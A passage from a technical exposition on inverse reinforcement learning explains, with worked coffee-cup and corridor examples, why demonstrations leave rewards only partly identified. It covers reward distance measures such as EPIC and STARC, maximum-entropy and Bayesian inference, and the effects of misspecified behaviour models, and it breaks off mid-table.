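Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward function other than positive scaling or potential shaping may lead to suboptimal behaviour in some environment. Someone who knows which environment the agent will face can make some other changes without causing suboptimal behaviour.

### Changes that one environment conceals

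Suppose an arm nudges a cup, which slides into place with probability 0.9 and tips over with probability 0.1. One reward function gives 1 for a slide and −9 for a tip, and another gives 0 for both. The expected reward of the nudge is zero under both, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9, so they rank every policy the same way, although the first describes a person who hates spills and the second a person who does not care. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls this S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. The rewards for an action's possible outcomes can change as long as their probability-weighted average stays the same. On a more slippery table the probabilities would change, and the two expected rewards would no longer be equal. This kind of ambiguity does not arise if the reward can depend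 only on the state and the action.

The reward for a step that can never happen can take any value without changing behaviour, because it contributes nothing to any average. The same is true of steps from states the agent cannot reach. For Alice's robot, the reward for driving into lava can be any number on a site without lava.

All these changes preserve the ranking of every policy in the environment, good or bad. An observer who cares only about the best behaviour can allow more. Skalse and colleagues say that R₂ comes from R₁ by an optimality-preserving transformation if there is some function Ψ of the state such that

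E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. Here E is the average over the next state S′, and Ψ acts as the table of best obtainable returns under the new reward. The condition means that the old optimal actions achieve those returns and all other actions fall short, by any amount at all. In the corridor, the reward for stepping back from M can be anything below 0.19. At 0.1 or at −1,000, the best policy still goes straight to the goal.

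Two rewards with the same optimal policy may still rank imperfect policies differently. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses an exact test for the whole ranking, under which two rewards order all policies identically in an environment if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. This stricter standard is usually the better one to aim for, because a learning algorithm that stops short of the optimum will pick an imperfect policy, which may be tolerable under one reward and very poor under the other.

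### What each kind of demonstrator reveals

Whether any of this ambiguity does harm depends on what the observer plans to do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues give a clean way to put this. They treat a source of data as a function f that turns a reward into what the observer sees, for example the policy of an optimal expert. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards produce identical data and no quantity of it will separate them. So f sorts all possible rewards into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. The intended use is a function too, g, for example the one that turns a reward into an optimal policy for a certain robot. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

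f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

in other words, if every reward in a group serves the purpose equally well.

In the coffee example, a demonstration of P1 alone leaves H1 and H2 in the same group, which does no harm until a box blocks P1. Data showing every path that the person considers best would put them in different groups, because a person with H1 cares only about keeping the cup upright and sometimes takes P2, while a person with H2 also cares about the laptop and never does.

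This last point is why the theorem about optimal experts requires the expert to take every optimal action with positive probability. An expert who takes only one of them reveals less. The other two theorems concern experts who make mistakes, and both use Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. A Boltzmann-rational expert here applies the exponential rule to single actions instead of whole paths, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). A maximum-causal-entropy expert maximises the expected return plus a bonus, with weight 1/β, for keeping its choices unpredictable. Its action probabilities take the same exponential form, but with a version of Q that includes the future bonuses.

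| What the observer knows perfectly | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
|---|---|
| The values Q(s, a) | S′-redistribution |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| A maximum-causal-entropy policy | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any optimality-preserving transformation |

An expert who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward function than a perfect one, because the frequency of the mistakes depends on how much worse the wrong action is. In the corridor, the values at M are 1 for going on and 0.81 for turning back. With β = 10, a Boltzmann-rational agent goes on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.9)), or 87%. An observer who sees that frequency and knows β can infer the gap of 0.19. If the reward for turning back had been −1,000, the agent would almost never have turned back, whereas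 a perfect agent behaves the same way in both cases. Shaping lowers both values at M by 5, so the gap is unchanged and the observer cannot detect the shaping.

Positive scaling is missing from the two middle rows because the theorems assume β is known. If the observer doesn't know β, they can't determine the reward's scale from the policy, because doubling the reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged.

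In practice, observers see trajectories, not the policy itself. With a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy expert, this adds ambiguity only about the rewards for unreachable steps, which can take any value, because such an expert eventually tries every step it can reach. An optimal expert leaves much more ambiguity, because the reward is almost unconstrained in states that the expert could reach but never visits. Skalse and colleagues explain the one restriction: the rewards for steps leading off the expert's usual route may have to be low enough to keep the detour unattractive.

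Infinitely many demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational expert would determine the reward function up to changes that preserve the ranking of all policies in that environment. Even an optimal expert's demonstrations reveal enough to compute an optimal policy there. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of most data sources is no problem for that purpose, with noiseless comparisons between trajectories as an exception, but they add that the same ambiguity may be a problem in a different environment.

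How reassuring this is depends mostly on the assumption about mistakes. Suppose an expert acts optimally but slips one time in ten and presses a random button. The slips don't depend on the reward, so they reveal no more about it than the optimal policy does. The distracted coffee carrier breaks the assumption in another way, and an algorithm that assumes a single β for everything would infer indifference from the inattention. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and that their results describe infinite data, while real data sets can be quite small.

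### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues arrive at the same freedom for maximum-causal-entropy experts by another route, and their version has the advantage of being a formula. They write λ for the weight on unpredictability, which is 1/β above. Let V(s) be the highest obtainable sum of returns and bonuses from state s, and let T(s′|s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The optimal policy is then

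π(a|s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/λ), where Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′)

and f(s, a) is the unknown reward. Take the logarithm of the first equation, substitute the second, and solve for f. The result is the formula in their Theorem 1:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

The v is lower-case because the theorem allows it to be any function of the state. For each choice of v, the formula gives the one reward under which π is the optimal policy and v is the value function.

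Most of the proof shows that v is the table of values for the reward constructed using v. Cao and colleagues take the difference between the true values and v, and show that its largest entry is at most γ times itself and its smallest is at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the largest entry cannot be positive and the smallest cannot be negative, so the difference is zero everywhere.

With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so even a perfectly known policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state, and these are the values v(s). The rewards from two choices of v differ by potential shaping, with the potential equal to minus the difference in v, so the formula agrees with the table above. Redistribution does not appear, because f does not depend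 on the outcome of an action.

In the corridor, with λ = 0.1 and the original reward, a maximum-causal-entropy agent at M goes on to the goal about 85% of the time. This is slightly lower than the Boltzmann figure because turning back leads to another choice at M, which earns another entropy bonus. If we set v = 0 everywhere, the formula gives rewards of 0 for moving to M, −0.02 for reaching the goal and −0.19 for turning back. If we set v(S) = 0.914 and v(M) = 1.016, it gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The first reward function penalises turning back and gives no positive reward for reaching the goal, but it produces the same behaviour in this corridor as the original.

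A popular family of inverse reinforcement learning methods treats trajectories as exponentially more likely the higher their total reward. Cao and colleagues observe that these methods implicitly treat the values as constant, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator attends only to immediate reward. This assumption supplies the n missing numbers, so the methods return a single answer.

Imitating the expert in the same environment does not require the missing information. Cao and colleagues, however, want to use the reward to predict what people will do when conditions change, and for that the choice of v matters. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that decision rules fitted under one policy regime fail under another. They show that observing the same person under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can determine the reward up to a constant.

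### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Two rewards are either equivalent or not, but a researcher who has learned a reward usually wants to know how close it is to the true one. Subtracting one set of values from the other is a poor way to measure this. Multiplying a reward by a thousand changes its values greatly but leads to the same behaviour, while flipping the sign of a tiny reward barely changes its values but leads to the opposite behaviour.

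The usual alternative is to train an agent on the learned reward and watch how it behaves. Gleave and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, does not distinguish a bad reward from bad training, and can miss serious errors. Their example has three states, with a user who prefers A to B and B to C. An agent trained on a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B goes to A, so its behaviour does not reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

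Their own measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, first puts each reward into a standard form that no shaping can alter:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the researcher picks. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers the reward for leaving s by 1. It also lowers the average reward for leaving s by 1, which the formula subtracts, so the effect disappears. The correlation ρ between the two standard forms, over a chosen spread of transitions, then gives the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones, and scaling does not affect it.

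In the coffee cup example, correlating the returns is enough because there is only a single choice among three paths. The returns are 2, 2 and 0 under H1 and 4, 2 and 2 under H2. Their correlation is 0.5, which gives a distance of 0.5, even though P1 is a best path under both.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret, meaning the return lost by optimising one reward when the other is correct, even in untested environments. The limit is loose because it multiplies the distance by 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 when γ is 0.99, by the size of the reward, and by a factor that grows if the chosen transitions cover the agents' actual behaviour poorly. EPIC also ignores the environment's dynamics, so it may evaluate a reward on transitions that cannot occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward gives inaccurate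 values outside its training data, and proposes DARD, a measure that takes the dynamics into account.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of measures from a team that includes Gleave. It removes redistribution as well as shaping, using the values Vπ of some fixed policy, which can be as simple as acting at random:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − Vπ(s) + γVπ(S′)].

It then divides the result by its overall size to remove scale, and measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. Skalse and colleagues proved that this distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. They also proved that it gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a fraction of the range between the best and worst policies, so worst-case regret is low if and only if the distance is small. By their standard, EPIC provides neither bound,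 and they show that it can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

The two papers differ partly in what they hold fixed. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no measure can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments, since every policy does equally well where actions have no effect, and regret is then always zero. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing a single environment. That trade-off is worthwhile if the robot will work where it trained, but EPIC's weaker guarantee covers more cases when the deployment environment is unknown.

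To compare the measures, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and checked how well each measure tracked the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.856 for STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC, so the older measures were still useful. But a different way of normalising and measuring distance lowered the correlation for the EPIC standard form to 0.052.

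Reward distances are harder to compute for simulated robots, because nobody can list all the robots' states and the distance has to be estimated from samples. Skalse and colleagues compared five hand-written rewards on Reacher, a MuJoCo task in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. On their scale, equivalent rewards should be 0 apart and opposite ones 2 apart. The estimated distance from the original reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, 1.26 for a version with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the original's negative. These estimates are in the right order, but the shaped copy produces the same behaviour as the original and should be at 0, so they are useful only for ranking candidates. The team attributes the error to sampling noise. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when only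 a few of the possible transitions are available.

All these measures compare two known rewards, so they are most useful on benchmarks, where the researcher wrote the true reward and wants to know how closely an algorithm recovered it. A person's intended reward is not available for comparison, but Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping the rewards that different methods or data sets produce and trusting the larger groups more. This works only if the methods make independent errors. For example, ten algorithms that learned from the same distracted person carrying coffee might agree closely and all be wrong about the laptop.

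## Inferring a reward from demonstrations and the assumptions this needs

Many rewards fit any set of demonstrations, but a robot has to act on one of them or on some weighting of them. Each method of inverse reinforcement learning has its own rule, chosen by the researcher, for selecting among rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell assume that the expert's policy is optimal and, in their basic version, that the reward depends only on the state. For a candidate reward R, let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the expert from then on. Because the expert's policy stays the same throughout, each Q(s, a) is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The condition that no action beats the expert's is therefore a set of linear inequalities, which many rewards satisfy. Writing a* for the expert's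 action, the program picks the reward that maximises

Σₛ [Q(s, a*) − max Q(s, a)] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

where the max runs over the other actions and every R(s) must lie between fixed limits. The bracket is the margin, the return that the expert would lose by taking the next-best action once. The penalty λ makes every non-zero reward costly, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. Without the limits, the program could increase the margin forever by multiplying the reward.

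The corridor from S through M to the goal shows how much these choices matter. Suppose each place has a reward between −1 and 1 that the agent receives on arrival, and the expert always walks straight to the goal. The discount factor is 0.9. The only real decision is at M, where going on returns R(goal) and turning back returns R(S) + 0.9R(M) + 0.81R(goal). The margin is therefore

0.19R(goal) − R(S) − 0.9R(M).

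With no penalty, the program sets R(goal) to 1 and the other two rewards to −1. With λ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at the goal would add 0.19 to the margin but 0.5 to the penalty, so the program sets R(goal) to 0 and leaves the other two rewards at −1. With λ above 1, every reward is zero.

At λ = 0.5, then, the program returns a reward that is negative at S and M and zero at the goal. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same ambiguity: an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. If someone opens a second exit at S, an agent with this reward leaves by it at once, because the way to the goal leads through M and incurs a penalty of 1, while an agent with the original reward of 1 for the goal still walks to the goal.

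Margin methods also need a demonstrator whose behaviour is clearly better than every alternative. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and that the features always miss something the expert cared about. This objection led to methods that model behaviour probabilistically.

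### Maximum entropy

If the intended reward is linear in a known list of features, two policies with the same expected feature totals have the same expected return, whatever the weights are. A learner that reproduces the expert's totals therefore does as well as the expert, even without knowing the weights. Abbeel and Ng built a method on this fact in 2004, but as Rawat and Rust point out, matching the totals does not determine the weights.

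Ziebart and colleagues added a rule for choosing among the policies that match. Their method picks the most random one:

maximise H(π) subject to E[φ(τ)] = φ_D,

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its unpredictability, E[φ(τ)] is its expected feature totals, and φ_D is the average totals in the demonstrations. The reasoning is that any less random policy would contain a pattern that the totals do not require. The solution has the exponential form of the maximum-causal-entropy expert from the previous section. For a single choice among paths it is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and the weights w are the multipliers that enforce the constraint.

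To find the weights, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It works backwards through the task to compute the policy for the current weights.
2. It runs that policy forwards to get the expected feature totals.
3. It moves each weight in proportion to the difference between the demonstrated total and the expected one.

If the demonstrator keeps the cup upright more often than the current policy does, the search raises the weight on an upright cup. It stops when the policy's feature totals match the demonstrator's. The resulting weights are also the maximum-likelihood estimate for a demonstrator who follows the exponential rule, so the preference for randomness amounts to a model of how the demonstrator behaves.

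The coffee example needs a fourth path, P4, to show what the entropy rule does. P4 tips the cup and passes close to the laptop. In ten demonstrations, the cup stays upright nine times and the arm stays far from the laptop eight times. These averages are consistent with any share for P1 between 70% and 80%. Maximum entropy treats the two features as independent and gives P1 72%, P2 18%, P3 8% and P4 2%. The corresponding weights are log 9 ≈ 2.2 for an upright cup and log 4 ≈ 1.4 for distance from the laptop. Because the method uses only the averages, it gives P4 2% even if the person never took that path.

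This approach predicts behaviour well. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues used it to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and got nearly 80% of the paths right in a held-out sample. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of, on Google Maps, fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But these results are for predicting and recommending routes on roads much like those in the data, so they don't show that the weights would remain right if the roads changed.

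### Bayesian inference

A Bayesian method does not have to choose a single reward. It starts with a prior, which gives each candidate reward a probability before any demonstrations, and multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward:

P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R) × P(R).

The result, called the posterior, is a new distribution over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the method for inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. They used the Boltzmann rule for P(data | R) and drew random samples from the posterior because there are too many possible rewards to list.

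In the coffee example there are only two candidates, H1 (only an upright cup matters) and H2 (the laptop matters equally). The three paths return 2, 2 and 0 under H1, and 4, 2 and 2 under H2. With β = 1, the probability that the person chooses P1 is

under H1: e² / (e² + e² + 1) = 0.468

under H2: e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e²) = 0.787.

If the two rewards were equally likely beforehand, the probability of H2 after one demonstration of P1 is 0.787 / (0.787 + 0.468), or about 63%. An observer who initially thought H1 was nine times as likely as H2 would put H2 at only 16% after the same demonstration.

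A demonstration of P1 is weak evidence for H2 because P1 is a best path under both rewards. Raising β does not help much, because even a perfectly reliable person with H1 takes P1 half the time. Starting from even odds, one demonstration of P1 therefore cannot raise the probability of H2 above two thirds. A demonstration of P2 is more informative because its probability is 0.468 under H1 and 0.107 under H2. It raises the probability of H1 from 50% to 81%, and cancelling it takes about three demonstrations of P1. Five demonstrations of P1 in a row would raise the probability of H2 from 50% to 93% if the person weighs the options afresh each time. If the person is repeating a habit, the last four add very little.

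Now suppose that every available path passes the laptop at the same distance. The laptop term then adds the same amount to every return, so it contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every term of the denominator in the Boltzmann rule, and that factor cancels. Every path has the same probability under H1 as under H2, so even odds stay even however many demonstrations the person gives.

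The three methods treat the same evidence very differently:

| Method | One demonstration of P1 | Every path equally far from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program, weights limited to 2, small penalty | Weights (2, 2), which is H2 | Laptop weight is 0 |
| Maximum entropy | Both weights grow without limit | Laptop weight stays at its starting value |
| Bayesian, even prior | 37% H1, 63% H2 | 50% H1, 50% H2 |

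The linear program picks H2 because P2 ties with P1 under H1, which leaves no margin. Maximum entropy sends the weights to infinity because only a person who always takes P1 would match the demonstrated features exactly, so in practice the method needs more data or a penalty on large weights. When the demonstrations contain no information about the laptop, the linear program's answer implies that the person does not care about it, as does the maximum entropy answer if the search starts from zero, which it often does. Only the Bayesian answer shows that it is still uncertain whether the person cares, which is a good reason to prefer it for a robot that may later have to choose between two distances.

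The reward inferred by the Bayesian method still depends on the prior and the model of behaviour. Rawat and Rust note Ramachandran and Amir's finding that the linear program gives the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Anyone who uses the program therefore implicitly assumes that most states carry no reward. To see the effect of the behaviour model, suppose a driver can turn left onto a single road or right towards a fork, and all three routes to the destination are equally good. Under Ramachandran and Amir's rule, the driver compares only the best return after each turn, so the left road gets half the traffic and each branch of the fork gets a quarter. Under maximum entropy, each route gets a third. If an observer sees half the drivers turn left, the Bayesian rule implies that the routes are equally good, while maximum entropy implies that the left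 road's return is higher by log 2, or about 0.7.

### Newer selection rules

Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from choices over time, and they often solve it by fixing the reward of one action in every state. This supplies the one number per state that a maximum-causal-entropy policy leaves undetermined. In the corridor, assuming that steps between S and M earn nothing in either direction is enough to recover the goal's reward of 1. In a study of serial fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, readers can stop at any episode, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero. Rawat and Rust call such assumptions "far from innocuous", because a wrong assumption produces wrong rewards that still fit the behaviour perfectly.

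Shehab and colleagues study rewards that change over time, as when an agent explores, then gets thirsty and heads for water, then goes home. These rewards are more ambiguous than constant ones because one number can be chosen freely for every state at every time step. Their first rule picks the reward that changes the fewest times. The algorithm works backwards from the last time step, extending an interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy within it. It then records a switch and starts a new interval. They prove that this minimises the number of switches.

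They tested the rule on a 5 × 5 grid with 50 time steps and five switches. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches, but it needed 8 million trajectories to do as well from demonstrations. With one million it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 about one. It tends to find too few because fewer switches can also explain noisy data. The experiment was built to satisfy the assumption that rewards change abruptly, which would not hold for a person whose wants drift gradually.

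Their second rule selects rewards that combine as few features as possible, without knowing the features in advance. If the rewards at each time step form the columns of a matrix, the number of features is the matrix's rank, and the method minimises a standard approximation to that rank. The recovered rewards transferred well to grids with added walls or sticky squares. On the grid with walls, the resulting policy gave the correct behaviour a log-likelihood of −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for a maximum-entropy baseline. The baseline was at a disadvantage because it had to use a single reward for the whole run.

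Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use a bad policy as a reference point. They assume that several imperfect people give demonstrations and that each person's return falls short of the best by at most a known amount. Every demonstrator rules out some rewards, and the feasible reward set contains those that remain. From this set the method picks the reward that maximises

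r · (d_demo − d_bad),

where d_demo lists how often the demonstrators, on average, take each action in each state, and d_bad does the same for a policy known to be poor. A constant reward gives a difference of zero, so the rule avoids it whenever some feasible reward separates the two.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the recovered reward, so 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the new method's shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. The maximum entropy method's shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted a reward to the pooled behaviour, in which nearly everyone misses nearly every shortcut. Kim and colleagues gave the new method limits on how imperfect the demonstrators might be, and they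 acknowledge that such limits may not be available in practice.

The choice of bad policy can determine which reward the robot infers. In the coffee example, suppose the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the person demonstrates P1. If the bad policy is P2, the gap in return equals the weight on the laptop, so the rule puts all the weight there. If the bad policy is P3, the gap equals the weight on an upright cup, so the rule puts all the weight on that and none on the laptop. P1 is optimal under both rewards. Naming a bad policy therefore gives the robot information about what matters, and the designer should choose the policy accordingly.

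### Separating wants from planning ability

All these methods assume a link between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the observer has to infer that link as well as what people want.

1. Behaviour comes from two things, a reward R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns a reward into a policy, including all the person's biases and mistakes. Writing π for the policy, p(R) = π.

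2. An observer sees only π, and every reward is compatible with it. For any R, there is a planner that produces π from R, for example one that ignores the reward and outputs π every time. Seeing the person in more environments does not have to help, because the planner can cover those too.

3. The usual remedy when too many theories fit is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

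4. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. Since every compatible pair produces π in one easy step, none can be much simpler than π itself. But a few extra lines of code turn π into a person who wants nothing and happens to follow π. A few more turn it into a short-sighted person whose only reward is for doing what π prescribes, or into one who hates doing so and always picks the worst option.

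5. Reversing both parts changes nothing that an observer can see. If a person with reward R and planner p behaves in a certain way, so does a person with reward −R and a planner that first flips the sign of the reward. The second description is only slightly longer than the first.

6. The pair that people would accept as reasonable is complicated. It has to record, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect is greater for chocolate than for wine. Many of these details depend on judgements about what counts as a mistake, and such judgements vary between cultures and even within one person. The policy alone does not contain them.

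A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd pairs over the reasonable one, and does not distinguish a reward from its opposite. For example, the person who carries the coffee along P1 may want to protect the laptop and keep the cup upright, or may want to spill coffee near the laptop but consistently act against that wish.

The fifth step is hard to dispute, since it needs only a programming language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length. The sixth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. They concede that simplicity depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair has the shortest description. Even if the sixth step is wrong, the fifth is enough to cause a problem, because a robot that cannot tell a reward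 from its negative might do the worst possible thing.

### Three ways to respond

The first response is to assume that people are at least partly rational. The Boltzmann rule expresses this assumption in the sign of β. A person with weights (2, 2) and β = 1 chooses P1 with probability 0.787, and so does a person with weights (−2, −2) and β = −1, because the formula depends only on the product of β and the return. Every practical method assumes that β is positive, which no amount of behaviour could establish. Even with this assumption, some absurd rewards still fit the behaviour, such as a reward for acting as the expert does.

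Armstrong and Mindermann accept that some assumption of this kind is necessary and call it a "normative assumption", since it concerns what counts as reasonable behaviour. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and how well they pursue it, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions beyond simplicity, and a robot could have them too. They object that the Boltzmann rule allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. If someone repeatedly makes the same mistake, an algorithm that uses the rule infers that the person wants the result.

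The second response is to measure people's biases in tasks where the reward is known. If R is known and π is observed, only the planner is unknown, so an observer can learn the planner and then use it to infer the reward in another task. For example, the observer could watch someone carry cups in a game with stated prizes and learn how often and in what way that person errs, including whether β is positive. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) credits Rohin Shah and colleagues with pioneering work in 2019 to learn behaviour models from data. Shah's team learned the behaviour model and the reward in separate steps, and concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties.

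This response replaces one assumption with two others: that the person is pursuing the stated prize, and that they plan the same way when there is no set prize. Either can be false; for example, people may plan more carefully in a short game than in their own kitchen. But these assumptions are easier to test than a general claim about human rationality, because the researcher can vary the game and see whether the estimated biases stay the same.

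The third response is to collect other evidence, such as answers to questions, corrections, or choices between two behaviours. The argument still partly applies, because answering a question is also behaviour, and a perverse planner could produce false answers as easily as perverse actions. But it is much more plausible that people usually answer a clear question truthfully than that they carry coffee optimally, and an assumption about honesty can correct errors caused by an assumption about skill.

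My own reading of Armstrong and Mindermann's result would be too strong if it led anyone to give up on demonstrations.

 

The inferred reward can be no more trustworthy than the behaviour model, so it matters how wrong that model can be before the inference becomes unreliable.

### Errors in the behaviour model

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study what happens when an algorithm assumes one model of the demonstrator's behaviour but the demonstrator follows another. They suppose that the algorithm has unlimited data and finds a reward that fits. For three behaviour models, they determine which mismatches still guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies, and which guarantee one that ranks all policies correctly.

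| Model the algorithm assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking is uncertain even without errors |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

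The Boltzmann model performs best. An expert in the corridor who presses a random button one time in ten and otherwise acts optimally goes on 95% of the time at M. An algorithm that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 10 infers that turning back is worse by log(19)/10, or about 0.29, when the true difference is 0.19, but it still ranks going on above turning back. The correct ranking is no longer guaranteed if the demonstrator's most frequent action is a mistake, which is what a systematic bias produces.

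Under any of the three models, a small error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can leave the inferred reward far from the true one. In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that such an error would lead to a similar reward. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this is not guaranteed. It measured the difference between the rewards with a STARC distance, here scaled to a maximum of 1. If the discount factor or the dynamics are wrong by any amount, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

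Suppose that, in the corridor, the person's discount factor is 0.89 but the algorithm assumes 0.9. Potential shaping with Φ(M) = 100 gives a reward of 90 for moving from S to M, −99 for reaching the goal and −100 for stepping back to S. With a discount factor of 0.9, this reward is equivalent to the original, so the algorithm cannot rule it out. With 0.89, each loop from S to M and back returns 90 − 0.89 × 100 = 1. Looping forever returns about 4.8 and going to the goal returns about 1.9, so an agent that uses this reward with the person's discount factor never reaches the goal. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an error of 0.01 would be a very good result.

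The third finding concerns small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable with limited data. Skalse and Abate proved that if the policy in a behaviour model varies continuously with the reward, as it does in the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models, arbitrarily small errors rule out any guarantee that the inferred reward is closer to the true one than the maximum distance of 1. In the coffee example, a person with weights (0.01, 0.01) takes P1 33.6% of the time, and a person with the opposite preferences, (−0.01, −0.01), takes it 33.1% of the time. It would take a very large number of demonstrations to tell them apart.

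These worst cases are less alarming than they sound. The person with weights of 0.01 hardly cares which path the arm takes, so getting the sign wrong does little harm. The corridor reward with entries of 90 and −99 fits, but a method that penalises large rewards would not choose it. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the negative results, as long as the true reward is still included. They also report that Chan and colleagues (2021) confirmed experimentally that wrong behaviour models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but found that the errors shrink as the model improves. Even so, the theorems imply that a nearly correct behaviour model is not enough by itself to justify confidence in the inferred reward.

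### Options the person did not have

A behaviour model also needs a list of the options the person was choosing from, and this list can be wrong even if the rest of the model is right. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging stands out, and never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

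The same thing can happen in the coffee example. Suppose P1 is out of the person's reach, and the person chooses P2 over P3. Between these two options, the probability of choosing P2 is 0.88 under H1 and 0.5 under H2, so even odds should move to 64 to 36 in favour of H1. If the robot's model includes P1 as an option, the odds move to 81 to 19 instead, because the robot wrongly counts the person's not taking P1 as evidence of indifference to the laptop.

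Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of such errors in four 20 × 20 grids with lava. A simulated person picked the best demonstration from one set of options, and a robot inferred the reward as if the person had chosen from a different set. They measured how much return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so assuming the wrong set often does no harm. The average loss was much higher for one kind of error, where each set contained options that the other lacked and only the robot's set contained the best option. The largest losses there were about ten times those for neighbouring kinds of error. At the extreme, the robot takes the person's choice for the worst available and learns the opposite of what the person wants.

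In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal". The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, so it counted a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal as valid. Because of this mismatch, when the person walked through lava to reach the goal, the robot badly misjudged how much the person minded lava.

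Some errors about which options the person had cancel out on average. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either the set they have or the set the robot assumes, and each set is as likely to be the robot's as the person's. Assuming too many options then hurts in some cases and helps in others. The person would make the same choice when the best option is in both sets, so before recording anything, it is worth checking that the demonstrator can reach the best path and knows it exists.

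## Using several environments to pin the reward down

Even with a correct behaviour model and unlimited demonstrations, a single environment leaves part of the reward open, and that part can matter as soon as a robot works somewhere else. Suppose a simulated arm can push a box towards a goal. The push succeeds with probability 0.8 and tips the box into a ditch with probability 0.2. The arm can also take a safe action worth 0.3. Two rewards fit the demonstrations:

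| | Reward A | Reward B |
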